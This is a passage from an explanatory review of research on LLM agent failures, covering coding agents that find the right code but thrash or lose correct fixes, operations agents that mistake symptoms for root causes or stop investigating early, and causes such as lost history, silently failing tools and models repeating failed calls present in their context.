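An agent can misjudge a bug even when it is looking in the right place. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' work with the original developers' fixes, using 16,758 runs of seven models in three scaffolds. This is a different team from the Kim and Park group that studied OpenRCA. Columbia University presents the project on a DAPLab page, while the paper lists AWS AI Labs and Monash University as the affiliations.

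For each run, the researchers measured how many of the files and functions in the developers' fix the agent had found, read and edited. On SWE-bench Verified, the five stronger models edited at least half of those functions in 65% to 69% of their failed runs with SWE-agent and 61% to 68% with OpenHands. In these runs, the agents found the relevant code but did not work out the right change to it.

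This result depends heavily on the tasks. On PolyBench Verified, a set of 382 tasks in four programming languages, the same five models with SWE-agent edited the right functions in only 21% to 33% of their failures. There the agents more often failed to find the right files or read the right functions.

The researchers then classified 914 SWE-agent failures on SWE-bench Verified in which the agent had edited the right functions. In 29.1% of them, the agent made at least three edits to the right file, but none survived into the final fix. The researchers label this "confused thrashing". In another 10.6%, the agent came close to the developers' fix but later overwrote or damaged its own work. The paper groups both patterns under the term "coherence collapse".

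In one thrashing run, GPT-5 tried to fix how Django interprets two-digit years in dates. The agent changed the right code at step 22, but with the wrong logic, and rewrote it at step 28 without fixing it. Two more edits failed because the agent tried to replace text it had already changed. It then abandoned the file, and its final fix altered unrelated code.

In a run on another Django bug, Qwen3-32B diagnosed the problem correctly and had the right fix at step 34. It attempted the same repair again 14 steps later, replacing a larger block of code, and accidentally deleted a line that the program needed. The researchers found five runs in which the agent had reproduced the developers' fix exactly and then lost it. All five lost fixes passed the full test suite when the researchers submitted them.

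Those five runs are stronger evidence than the thrashing figure. The rule in the paper's appendix classifies a run as confused thrashing mainly when it has at least three edits to the right file and little overlap with the developers' fix. It does not check whether the edits rest on one mistaken diagnosis or on several ideas. Some of the thrashing runs are probably wrong-cause repair, but others may be reasonable attempts at a hard problem. When the researchers varied their thresholds slightly, the total for coherence collapse ranged from 36% to 56%.

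Thrashing made up 10.5% of the failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 52.9% in the longest quarter. Kim and colleagues point out that thrashing probably makes runs longer, so the figures are not evidence that long runs cause thrashing. The share of runs that damaged a nearly correct fix stayed at about 10% or 11% regardless of run length.

### Is a run really lost after lock-in?

Lock-in is judged by what the agent did next. Zhao and colleagues state that they call an error unrecoverable if they saw no recovery from it, even though recovery may have been possible. In the website run, the error at step 23 showed exactly what was wrong, and finished web pages are easy to move. The annotators still placed lock-in at step 6 because the agent never corrected the mistake. Nobody could have known at step 6 that it never would. When the researchers had a model judge runs in progress, it caught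 at most 29% of those already past lock-in.

Rerunning an agent from the middle of a failed run gives a better test. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this with 47 failed SWE-bench Verified runs of Qwen3.6-27B. They rebuilt the state of the computer at many points in each run, reran the agent repeatedly from each point, and recorded how often it succeeded. From these results they estimated how the chance of success changed from step to step in each run.

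At step 6 of one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, a search turned the agent's attention to the wrong class. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from just before that step and in none of 32 from just after it. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop in success rate came at or before the agent's first edit, which supports the view that a wrong diagnosis often settles the outcome before any repair begins. *PAUSE* (2026) describes a related method that returns failed runs to a reasoning step before the first source-code edit and adds a new repair plan.

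The reruns also suggest caution about naming one decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, none of which accounted for half of the loss. When four model judges read the logs and marked the first mistake, the chance of success had not fallen at 66% of the steps they marked. A human annotator did not do much better, with no fall at five of the ten marked steps that the researchers tested. This does not refute the labels from Zhao and colleagues, who asked their annotators for the decisive error rather than the first mistake, but it does show that a careful reader can easily pick a step that did not lower the agent's chance of success.

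The two studies roughly agree on when runs go wrong. Shen and colleagues found the largest drop in the chance of success at a median of 28% of the way through a run, close to the other study's step 7 of 27 (about 26%). The studies differ more on how long recovery remains possible. In the reruns, the point of no return, where the chance of success was below 15% with high confidence, came a median of six steps after the largest drop. The annotators found a median gap of one step between the decisive error and lock-in. The different tasks and models may explain some of this difference, but hindsight may also have made lock-in look earlier to the annotators than it was.

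Zhao and colleagues found that successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12, and they recommend capping recovery effort. But some of that difference arises because a successful recovery ends as soon as it works, whereas a failed one continues until the agent gives up or the run ends. Harder errors also take longer to fix. Zhao and colleagues also cite a study of 9,374 runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção, in which the link between long runs and failure reversed once they accounted for task difficulty.

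Whether stopping helps depends on what the agent does instead. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting at the best measured points would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, assuming no run that was going to succeed was restarted. Restarting every run at step 10 would lower the rate by 7 percentage points, because some of those runs would have succeeded.

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could recover 50 runs that had each failed the same requirement five times in a row. They gave the agent, running on GPT-5.4, a copy of each run's final state and told it to try a different approach. When it continued from that state, it completed 8% of the tasks. When it could return the files and its own history to an earlier point, while keeping a summary of what had failed, it completed 30%, so at least 15 of the runs were still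 recoverable.

Zhuang and colleagues found that an agent did worse on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when it started over than when it continued. It solved 70.8% of the tasks when it restarted after each failed check, 78.7% when it continued, and 83.1% when it could return to an earlier point. A restart discards the agent's correct work along with its mistakes. On one task from the researchers' own benchmark, an agent running GPT-5.4 mini restarted 26 times without success, each time losing the repairs it had already completed to a software library.

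## Do operations agents settle too early on one explanation of an outage?

Operations agents often settle on an explanation too early. Kim and colleagues found that the agent mistook a symptom for the cause in 40% of 1,675 runs on OpenRCA, the collection of recorded outages described earlier. It is less clear how often agents keep an explanation after later output contradicts it. Runs in which they do so tend to end in a wrong diagnosis, but the main evidence comes from older open models.

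An agent persists in the strict sense when it sees evidence against its diagnosis and keeps the diagnosis anyway. An agent that accepts the first plausible finding and stops searching doesn't meet this definition, because it has not yet seen a good reason to drop the finding. Making an agent collect more evidence should help if it stops too early, but may do little if it disregards the evidence it already has.

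### Why the first anomaly is often an effect

In this invented outage, a full disk brings down an online shop:

```
09:02  disk on host-3          98% full
09:03  database (on host-3)    writes take 4 s, normally 0.01 s
09:04  checkout service        memory 91%, requests waiting
09:05  web front end           errors on 30% of requests   <- alert
```

A database problem can trigger an alert from the front end, where customers notice the trouble. An agent that starts there finds real anomalies in the front end and then high memory use in the checkout service. It could reasonably stop at the checkout service, because high memory use causes many outages, but in this example the memory filled up because requests were waiting for the database.

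When four components look abnormal and only one is the cause, an agent that picks one at random will be right a quarter of the time. An agent that accepts the first anomaly it finds near the alert will usually do worse.

Some anomalies have nothing to do with the outage. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) flagged a metric as abnormal when it was more than three standard deviations from its average, a common rule. If readings followed a bell curve, about one in 370 would be flagged by chance. A system that records thousands of readings will therefore nearly always have a few anomalies for an agent to find.

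Log messages can also mislead a model. In one example from Riddell and colleagues, a web service logs an error in another service that it calls, but the model names the web service as the root cause.

Prominent evidence can also draw attention away from the fault. The researchers repeated their tests with one kind of data removed each time. Diagnoses got worse without metrics or logs, but often improved without request traces. Removing traces raised the share of runs with a fully correct hypothesis by up to about 6 percentage points. With traces, the models often concentrated on calls between services and overlooked other links, such as which machine a service runs on. In the shop example, that link connects the database to the full disk.

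An agent that names the wrong component in a recorded outage gets no feedback from the system. It can find contrary evidence only by making another query, so it won't discover its mistake if it stops early. A coding agent that misjudges a bug, by contrast, usually sees a test fail eventually.

### How often agents mistake a symptom for the cause

Kim and colleagues used Claude Code, running on Opus 4.5, to look for errors in the OpenRCA runs. For each type of error, it answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent had mistaken a symptom for the root cause. One run could contain several errors. The researchers say they verified every classification.

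| Model | Mistook a symptom for the cause | Did not check a finding against other data | Fully correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.2% | 35.4% | 3.9% |
| Solar Pro 2 | 34.9% | 13.4% | 5.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 45.1% | 19.1% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.4% | 12.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.0% | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| All runs | 39.9% | 18.6% | about 7.5% |

Even the most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, mistook a symptom for the cause in 40% of its runs. Claude Sonnet 4 made this mistake least often but had the lowest accuracy. It had other reasons to fail, since 65.5% of its runs also contained faulty analysis code.

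About 92% of all runs failed, so mistaking a symptom for the cause can account for at most 43% of the failures. Two other errors were more common. In 64% of runs, the agent skipped relevant components or metrics, for example by checking only processor load and not the network, although its prompt listed both. In 71% of runs, it misinterpreted the data it had retrieved and gave a coherent explanation that the data did not support.

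That last category may include some persistence. If an agent believes a database has run out of memory and then describes a normal memory reading as high, it has in effect ignored contrary evidence. But an agent with no prior belief can also misread a table, and the category does not separate the two cases.

Kim and colleagues argue that the shared scaffold is the main problem, because five models from different providers made the same errors at similar rates. They may be right, but they tested only one scaffold, and the rates would also be similar if language models of 2025 shared a weakness or if the tasks were very hard. A better test would keep the model fixed and change the scaffold.

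### When agents stop looking

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Cloud-OpsBench* and also measured how much evidence agents gather before they answer. They injected faults into an online shop running on Kubernetes, a system for managing applications across many machines. For each fault, they recorded the replies to about 487 queries that an agent might make. An agent can choose what to examine, as an engineer would, and the same query always returns the same reply.

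The researchers tested seven models on the 452 faults in the original version of the benchmark. Some agents gave a diagnosis without examining anything. Claude Sonnet 4 did this in 32% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 27%, compared with 4% for GPT-5 and none for DeepSeek-V3.2. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 blamed processor load for slow responses after reading only the general description in the alert.

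Wang and colleagues conclude that high accuracy requires extensive exploration. DeepSeek-V3.2 fits this conclusion, since it made the most queries (10 per run) and was right most often (73%). But GPT-5 was right in 67% of cases and GPT-4o in 49%, although both made about 5.6 queries per run. Which queries an agent makes and how well it interprets the replies seem to matter at least as much as how many it makes.

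A later version of the benchmark adds a second application, the ticket-booking system TrainTicket, and covers eleven models. For each fault, the researchers listed the facts an agent needed to confirm to support the correct diagnosis. GPT-5 made few wasted queries on the shop faults, but collected all of these facts in only 39% of runs. The researchers attribute the gap between how often agents answer correctly and how often they collect all the evidence mainly to agents stopping too soon.

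An agent can stop investigating too soon and still identify the right cause. In one run, the agent correctly concluded that a delay written into the code was slowing responses from the shop's product catalogue. It had seen alerts showing that response times had risen from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, and had found no relevant errors in the logs. But it never opened the code, which contained a three-second pause, and it had not ruled out a network delay, which could have caused a similar slowdown.

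Agents fairly often reach the correct diagnosis without collecting all the evidence for it. An agent running on GLM-5.1 correctly diagnosed 81% of the shop faults but collected complete evidence in only 68% of runs, so at least 13% of its runs were correct without full support. On TrainTicket, the figures were 55% and 38%, so at least 17% of runs were correct without full support. A benchmark that scores only the final answer counts these guesses as successes, but an engineer deciding whether to act on the diagnosis would still need to make the missing checks.

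The researchers then ran GLM-5.1 in five different set-ups, each with a limit of 50 queries:

| Set-up | Shop: correct | Shop: complete evidence | TrainTicket: correct | TrainTicket: complete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 81% | 68% | 55% | 38% |
| Plan first, then investigate | 76% | 64% | 62% | 50% |
| Review the draft diagnosis | 84% | 68% | 57% | 36% |
| OpenCode | 84% | 81% | 63% | 71% |
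| Codex | 86% | 83% | 67% | 81% |

With Codex or OpenCode, two scaffolds built for coding, the same model investigated for longer and gathered complete evidence much more often. This supports the view that the scaffold affects when an agent stops, although accuracy improved less than evidence gathering did. The longer investigations also used more tokens. On the shop faults, Codex used 2.3 times as many as the ordinary loop.

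Having the agent review its draft diagnosis against the evidence hardly changed how often it gathered complete evidence. The agent could investigate further during the review, so it presumably often judged that it already had enough evidence.

Showing an agent past cases can encourage it to settle early. In the original version of the benchmark, the researchers gave agents three successful diagnoses of faults from the same category as the current one. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 49% to 70%, but the share of its runs without a valid query also rose, from 2% to 13%. For Qwen3-235B, that share rose from 17% to 30%. The gain in accuracy is hard to interpret because choosing examples from the right category reveals part of the answer.

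In the later version, the researchers matched past cases by the reported symptom, because the category would be unknown in a real outage. Average accuracy across three models rose from 70% to 79% on the shop faults but fell from 58% to 56% on TrainTicket. Wang and colleagues note that similar symptoms can have different causes, so a past case may omit checks needed for the current outage.

### What the failed investigations look like

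Wang and colleagues also read some runs that ended in a wrong diagnosis. They chose the runs by hand to cover different faults and models, so the sample does not show how common each behaviour is.

One group of errors, which the researchers call search-control failures, concerns how agents decide what to examine next. Some agents inspected a single abnormal component, committed to a plausible explanation and stopped investigating. Others confirmed that the connections between services worked normally but did not then check the routing or configuration. This second error is closer to persistence, because the agent did not change direction after a result weakened its line of inquiry.

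Agents also made the opposite error and kept investigating after they had found the answer. Some learned that a service had been set to run zero copies, which fully explained the outage, but then kept issuing repeated or uninformative queries. Telling these agents to investigate for longer would not help them.

An agent's own tests can mislead it. Some agents tested the connection to a service using the wrong port (the numbered address at which a program accepts connections). The test failed, as it would have on a healthy system, but an agent could then mistake the failure for a symptom of the outage and base its diagnosis on it.

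### Keeping an explanation after contrary evidence

Riddell and colleagues come closest to measuring persistence with a wrong diagnosis, because they label it separately from a failure to consider alternatives. Their agents received a list of alerts and could use six simple tools to look up components, their alerts and the links between them. Each agent had to return three ranked hypotheses, each naming a component, a type of fault and the path by which the fault had spread.

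The test cases were 152 faults from MicroSS, an application with 24 components, and 148 from OpenRCA's online market, which has 60. The researchers compared six open models, from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to Command R+ with 104 billion. They used three ways of working:

- **Straight-shot:** the model gets all the information at once and answers without making any queries.
- **ReAct:** the agent alternates between reasoning and queries, as most agents do.
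- **Plan-and-execute:** the agent writes a plan, carries out its steps in turn and revises it as results come in.

DeepSeek-R1 could not call tools, so it did only the straight-shot version. Altogether, the researchers ran 48,000 diagnoses, which took 228 days of computing time.

GPT-5 then labelled 3,073 of the runs with 16 kinds of reasoning failure. These three are the most relevant to persistence:

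| Label | Definition | What the judge looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring bias | "Fixates prematurely on one hypothesis and neglects exploration of alternatives" | Fewer than two reasonable alternatives, or planned checks dropped without good reason |
| Failure to update belief | Fails to correct or withdraw claims "contradicted by later evidence or tool outputs" | A claim that survives after an alert or tool output has contradicted it |
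| Repetition or failure to resume | "Repeats planning or reasoning across turns without substantive progress" | Consecutive replies with the same plan or deliberation, leaving checks undone |

Anchoring is the early settling described above. Failure to update belief is persistence in the strict sense, and matches what earlier sections called ignored evidence. The judge's instructions give the example of an agent that claims Redis, an in-memory data store, is discarding entries. A later tool output shows Redis working normally, but the agent still makes the claim in its final answer.

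The repetition label refers to repeated text rather than repeated commands. According to the instructions, such repetition typically occurs when a reply is cut off and the agent restarts its plan instead of resuming it.

Runs with any one of the three failures were correct at least 15 percentage points less often than runs without it, and at most 55% as often. For example, if runs without anchoring were right 40% of the time, runs with it would be right at most 22% of the time. The same bounds held for choosing evidence arbitrarily. Because these figures are only bounds, they do not show whether ignoring contrary evidence is worse than never looking for any.

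These figures also don't show that the failures caused the wrong answers. They compare runs with a failure label to runs without one, and the two groups can differ in model and fault. A weak model might anchor often and diagnose badly for other reasons. The market faults were also much harder than the MicroSS faults. Qwen 3 32B, the most accurate model overall, included the right component and fault type among its three hypotheses in about 35% of MicroSS cases and under 10% of market cases.

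The judge may have strengthened the association because it was given the correct diagnosis. Its instructions were to treat the diagnosis as background and not to mark a failure merely because the agent got the answer wrong, but having the answer may still have made it more likely to find fault with the reasoning behind a wrong one. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 labelled runs and report an agreement of 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but 30 runs is a small sample for 16 labels.

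Agents had to give three hypotheses, and a run counted as correct if any of them was right, so an agent could be fixed on a wrong first choice and still succeed with its third. Agents also added weak hypotheses to fill the list. As a result, runs in which the agent blamed a component that had only observed a symptom were more likely to be correct. During a real outage, an engineer would probably try the top hypothesis first.

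Every case had only one fault. Real outages can involve several at once, and an agent that correctly explained one might have good reason to think its work was finished.

Llama 3.2 and Command R+ had the highest rates in the group of failures that includes anchoring, while the Qwen models had lower rates. But the Qwen models, along with Llama 3.2, did much worse on the group that includes repetition and failure to update. So a model that considers several explanations may not revise them well.

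Some agents had little new evidence to ignore. In the ReAct set-up, Qwen 3 4B used its tools to explore the system in only 23% of runs, compared with about 94% for the other models. In the other 77% of its runs, it could only have contradicted the initial alerts or its own earlier reasoning.

Even agents that explored were not much better at finding the cause. Llama 3.3 gave at least one path that existed in the MicroSS system in 61% of straight-shot runs, 73% of ReAct runs and 78% of plan-and-execute runs. But the share of runs with a fully correct hypothesis stayed between 29% and 31%. The additional queries helped the model describe how a fault could have spread, but not identify which fault had occurred.

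### Does planning make stalled reasoning worse?

Repetition was more strongly associated with wrong answers under plan-and-execute than under ReAct, by about 0.38 in relative risk. Riddell and colleagues suggest that the replanning step may prolong stalled reasoning, even though the agent can see the steps it has already taken. For example, an agent might rewrite the same plan after each disappointing result.

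A simpler explanation may be that repetition did more damage under plan-and-execute because it uses up cycles, and those runs were already close to the limit on the number of cycles. Under plan-and-execute, 87% of Qwen 3 4B's runs and 77% of Llama 3.2's ended in an execution error, such as reaching this limit. A run that ends this way usually has no answer to score.

Results from *Cloud-OpsBench* suggest that planning is not harmful in itself. When GLM-5.1 planned first, it did slightly worse on the shop faults but better on TrainTicket. GLM-5.1 is much more capable than the small models that failed in the other study, and may be able to revise a plan that they could only repeat.

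Planning also took more time. Command R+ needed 27 minutes per case under plan-and-execute, compared with about 5 minutes under either of the other methods, and its accuracy fell.

### Repeated queries

Operations agents also repeat queries that have already failed. Kim and colleagues call this "meaningless repetition" and report it at 17.6% for GPT-5 mini, 7.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 5.9% for GPT-OSS 120B. They found none in Gemini 2.5 Pro or Solar Pro 2.

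These percentages are shares of steps, although the table's heading gives the number of runs. GPT-5 mini's percentage corresponds to 116 repetitions, which implies about 660 steps, and the counts for all five models imply about 2,155 steps in total. But 1,675 runs at the reported average of 11.1 steps would contain about 18,600 steps, so the repetition figures seem to cover only about 12% of those steps.

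The paper does not explain the difference. Its other experiments include a set of 41 bank outages, and 41 runs of each model at about 10.5 steps per run would give roughly the same total. If the figures come from that set, GPT-5 mini repeated a failed approach just under three times per run. Either way, the 17.6% is not comparable to the 40% of runs in which an agent mistook a symptom for the cause.

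Repetition and early settling do not always occur together. Gemini 2.5 Pro never repeated a failed approach in the steps the researchers counted, but it mistook symptoms for causes about as often as the average model. GPT-5 mini had the highest rates of both.

Some of the repetitions may not count as persistence. In the OpenRCA scaffold, the controller that directs the investigation receives only a summary of what the executor did, and that summary may not show that the last instruction failed. Such errors became less common when the researchers gave the controller the executor's code and error messages.

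Repeated queries are easier to judge in *Cloud-OpsBench* because the system is recorded and cannot change. An identical query returns the same reply, so repeating it would be useful only if the agent no longer had the earlier reply.

In the later version of the benchmark, Qwen3-8B made about 16 queries in an average run on the shop faults, and about 7 of them (45%) were redundant. It collected complete evidence in only 19% of those runs. Qwen3-14B's redundancy rate was 26% on the shop faults and 31% on TrainTicket, while GPT-5 and GLM-5.1 made almost no redundant queries on the shop faults. The rate also depends on the set-up, since Qwen3-8B made about five queries per run in the original version and 16% were redundant.

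Wang and colleagues describe one clear case of persistence. Qwen3-14B queried a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs a program, and received an error indicating that the pod did not exist. It sent the same query again and continued until it reached the step limit. DeepSeek-V3.2 instead used such errors to correct its next query.

The researchers also suggest that some redundancy is useful, because 11% of DeepSeek-V3.2's queries in the original version were redundant and it was the most accurate model. The other results do not support this well. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate of redundant queries and the lowest accuracy, while GPT-5 was nearly as accurate as DeepSeek-V3.2 and made redundant queries at less than half the rate.

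### Repeating a remedy on a live system

None of these agents could try a fix, because OpenRCA and *Cloud-OpsBench* use recorded data and the tools in the study by Riddell and colleagues only look up information. The results therefore cannot show how often an agent would repeat a fix that had failed.

Agents that act on a system might abandon a wrong diagnosis more easily than agents that only diagnose, because only they see whether a fix works. If an agent restarts the checkout service in the shop example and customers still get errors, it has evidence against its explanation, much as a coding agent does after a failed test.

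The result of an action can also mislead an agent. Restarting the checkout service would clear its memory, and errors might fall for a few minutes before requests piled up again behind the slow database. If the agent checked during those minutes, its diagnosis would appear to be correct. When the errors returned, another restart would seem reasonable, and each one would appear to work.

Live systems also vary from one attempt to the next. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a half-second network delay leads to a chain of timeouts in one run and a successful retry in another. An agent may therefore have a good reason to try the same remedy twice, which makes persistence harder to identify than on a recorded system.

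AIOpsLab and ITBench are test beds that would allow such a study. They run live applications, inject faults and let agents use ordinary operations tools. Wang and colleagues classify both as scoring only the outcome. An agent that fixed a fault on its first attempt and one that fixed it after four pointless restarts could therefore both count as successes, and the difference would appear only in their logs.

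## Why do agents keep going with what has failed?

Different forms of persistence seem to have different causes. The evidence is strongest for the causes of exact repetition. The agent may have lost the record of an earlier failure, or the failed command may still be in its input and make the model more likely to write it again. Sometimes a tool reports a failure as a success, so the agent has no evidence that its approach failed. Researchers know much less about why an agent misreads or ignores output it can see.

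A log records only what an agent did, so testing an explanation means changing what the agent sees and checking whether it behaves differently. Logs are also not enough to establish that agents share human motives. People sometimes stay with a failing project because of the effort they have put into it, and an agent that spends 20 steps repairing the wrong file can look similar. But by then its input contains 20 steps of text about that file, which could keep it working on the file without any attachment to past effort.

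### The agent lacks the history it needs

The controller in OpenRCA's two-part agent sees only a summary of the executor's work, and that summary may not show that an instruction has failed. Kim and colleagues attribute the repetition they found to the controller's limited view.

The researchers tested this by changing what the two parts exchange. The executor now returned its code and complete output, including error messages, along with the summary. It also received more from the controller, including the full diagnostic analysis and the overall objective. Communication errors between the two parts became less common for all four models working on bank outages. The share of steps with such errors fell most for Claude Sonnet 4, by about 15 percentage points, and GPT-5 mini, by about 14.

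Those reductions include both repetition and other errors, such as code that did not do what the controller had asked. Less repetition can explain at most half of Claude Sonnet 4's reduction, because the model repeated itself so little before the change. GPT-5 mini had repeated itself most often, and less repetition could account for none, some or all of its 14-point reduction. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Solar Pro 2 had no repetition to remove. However, Kim and colleagues report that specific error messages, such as Python's `KeyError` for a missing entry, stopped the controller from blindly repeating instructions.

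The runs also shortened from an average of 11.9 steps to 9.2. Each step used about 25% more tokens, but total token use stayed nearly the same and running time fell by 22%. Accuracy improved only slightly. GPT-5 mini went from no fully correct diagnoses to two out of 41, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from one to three.

The agent also had no information about what was already in its computer's memory, where the executor kept data between steps. In two of the 41 bank tasks, the run crashed after the agent reloaded data it already had or failed to clear data it no longer needed. These crashes disappeared after the researchers added a monitor that stopped the code before memory ran out and warned the controller.

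Agents without a separate controller can also lose their history when the scaffold shortens or summarises older steps. SWE-agent shortens older tool outputs but keeps all of the agent's reasoning and commands, a method *The Complexity Trap* (2025) calls "observation masking". The agent can therefore have a record of a command but not of the error it produced.

The comparison by Chen and colleagues described earlier supports the idea that lost history causes repetition. Qwen3-8B looped about twice as often when the scaffold summarised its history, but it sometimes looped with its full history too, so lost history is not the only cause. It also doesn't always cause repetition, because the two models that never repeated a failed approach in OpenRCA worked with the same summaries as the others.

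### The tool output hides the failure

Some tools give the agent a wrong result without any sign of an error. The file search in Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, had this problem. *The hidden inefficiencies in AI coding (and how we find them)* describes how Kiro's developers, with users' permission, use a language model to analyse thousands of sessions a day for wasted steps.

Agents often searched for Python files with the pattern `*.py`. Some widely used search tools apply that pattern to every subfolder, but Kiro's search needed `**/*.py` to do so. With the shorter pattern, the search returned nothing and the system marked it as successful, so agents concluded that the files did not exist.

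Agents used a wrong pattern in 26.1% of searches, affecting about 23% of sessions. Each failed search led to about five extra turns, or roughly 1.3 per search overall, as agents opened files one by one, tried other queries or explored the folders. After the developers changed one line of the tool's description, wrong patterns fell to 0.3% of searches.

These are the company's own figures, and the developers did not run a controlled experiment. Even so, a drop from 26.1% to 0.3% is too large to explain easily by anything other than the change. The developers report how often agents used the wrong pattern afterward, but not how many turns the agents saved or whether they completed more tasks.

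The agents were not persisting at first, by the definition used here, because an empty result from an apparently successful search is a fair reason to think that a file does not exist. The website run described earlier began in much the same way, with GPT-5 working in the wrong folder after a command failed silently. A hidden failure can give an agent a false belief that it then keeps despite real evidence against it.

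A second case from Kiro shows that making a failure visible does not always prevent it. Kiro's command tool rejects `cd` and has a separate setting for the folder a command runs in, which the tool's description explained. Agents still used `cd` in 3.46% of commands and 18% of sessions, writing commands such as `cd src && npm test` to run the tests in the `src` folder. Every attempt failed. Agents took 2.7 turns on average to recover, and some never fully recovered within the session. The developers suggest that the models fell back on the usual pattern because they had seen it so often in training.

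The visible failure took up about half as many turns as the hidden one, as we would expect if agents use error messages. But the two mistakes also differ in other ways, and a wrong folder setting may be easier to fix than a missing file.

An agent can also see an error message that leaves out the reason for the failure. Kiro's developers found that agents repeatedly failed to edit a file after an automatic formatter had changed its layout following an earlier edit. The agent tried to replace text that no longer existed in that form, and the tool reported that it could not find the old text. An agent that doesn't know about the formatter may reasonably suspect a typing mistake and try again, when it should reread the file.

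Hidden failures cannot account for most persistence. Zhao and colleagues found that successful and failed runs received visible error signals at similar rates, though failed runs may have received them later. In the `sudo` run described earlier, for example, the agent received an explicit error message that the program did not exist.

### The model continues a pattern in its own context

A language model produces text by predicting what follows the text in its input, known as its context. If the context contains a failed command, the model may repeat the command partly because it already appears there.

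Researchers first studied this tendency to repeat in ordinary writing. In experiments reported in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), researchers repeated a sentence by hand in a model's context and measured how likely the model was to repeat it again. Each repetition tended to make another more likely, an effect they call self-reinforcement. *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation* (2023) traced the effect to repetition in the training data. Models trained on data with repeated patterns showed the effect even when the data was otherwise random, while a model trained on data without such patterns did not.

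Neither study involved agents, which usually receive an error message after a failed command. The important question for agents is whether this message outweighs the tendency to repeat.

#### Errors in a long calculation

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received one of the words and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

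Long inputs alone can make models less accurate. To separate that effect from that of past mistakes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an update as correct if the model added the right number, even when the previous total was wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. This was true even of models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect after an error-free history.

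Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training aimed at completing tasks may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern. The scaffold had also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

The models in this experiment used no tools and received no message saying that an answer was wrong, so it did not test agents. The researchers also read others' notes on failed agent runs and estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household) resembled the same effect. They found these cases by looking for descriptions of repeated mistakes, so the percentages show that agents repeat mistakes but not why.

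#### Wrong drafts

Reasoning protects models less when they have to read a failed attempt at the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions and told them to check each before writing a new one. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of open-weight models typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B dropped further, from 52% to 18% on one set after a single wrong draft. The strongest models lost much less. On the same set, GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1% and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8%, although both lost a few points on some other sets.

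The researchers tested whether the models were copying the drafts' structure with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, so the difference between two solutions can be measured by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. Solutions that a model wrote after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions the same model wrote without seeing one. Telling the model that the draft was wrong did not remove this tendency.

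That result suggests how an agent could make a series of different repairs that all keep the same mistaken structure. However, the tests covered reasoning problems, and the models could not run a command to check whether a new idea worked.

The contrast with Sinha and colleagues may come from what each task required the model to read. In their running-total task, a reasoning model could ignore its earlier answers and recalculate the sum. Cheng and colleagues told models to examine the failed draft, and agents also often have to consult their previous attempts.

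#### A failed tool call

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) used a setting closer to an agent's, testing six small models in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. For each task, he took a correct tool call and introduced a typical mistake, such as a missing argument or a date in the wrong format. He then compared how likely each model was to write that faulty call before and after he added the call and its error message to the context.

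The failure record made all six models more likely to make the faulty call, when it should have made them less likely to. Gumaan compared the faulty call with three alternatives, including the correct call, and found that the faulty call's average share of the probability rose from 6% to 54%. He also checked what each model would write if it always chose the most likely next token. No model would have written the exact faulty call before the failure, but afterwards the models would have repeated it in 19% of cases on average.

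He then separated the effect of the call's wording from that of the error message by replacing the error with a neutral acknowledgement. On a logarithmic scale, the two effects add up:

```
total change       = ln P(call after failure)       - ln P(call before)
effect of wording  = ln P(call after neutral reply) - ln P(call before)
effect of message  = ln P(call after failure)       - ln P(call after neutral reply)
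```

For SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest model, the total effect was 13.9, of which 11.7 came from the wording and 2.2 from the error message. The error message therefore slightly increased the chance of repetition, perhaps because it named the tool and the faulty argument again. Across the models, the wording accounted for 83% of the effect.

In a second test, three of the models received faulty Python programs along with the real error messages. The messages slightly reduced the chance of the model writing the same program again, but not enough to offset the far larger effect of having the program in the context, which made copying more likely. For SmolLM2-360M, the effect of having the program in the context was 71.0, compared with a reduction of 0.7 from the error message.

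Further changes to the record support this explanation. Shortening the error message and adding an instruction not to repeat failed calls each made almost no difference. Replacing the call with a brief description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the whole attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common as under the standard record, because a model that always picks the likeliest token will write the same call again given the same context.

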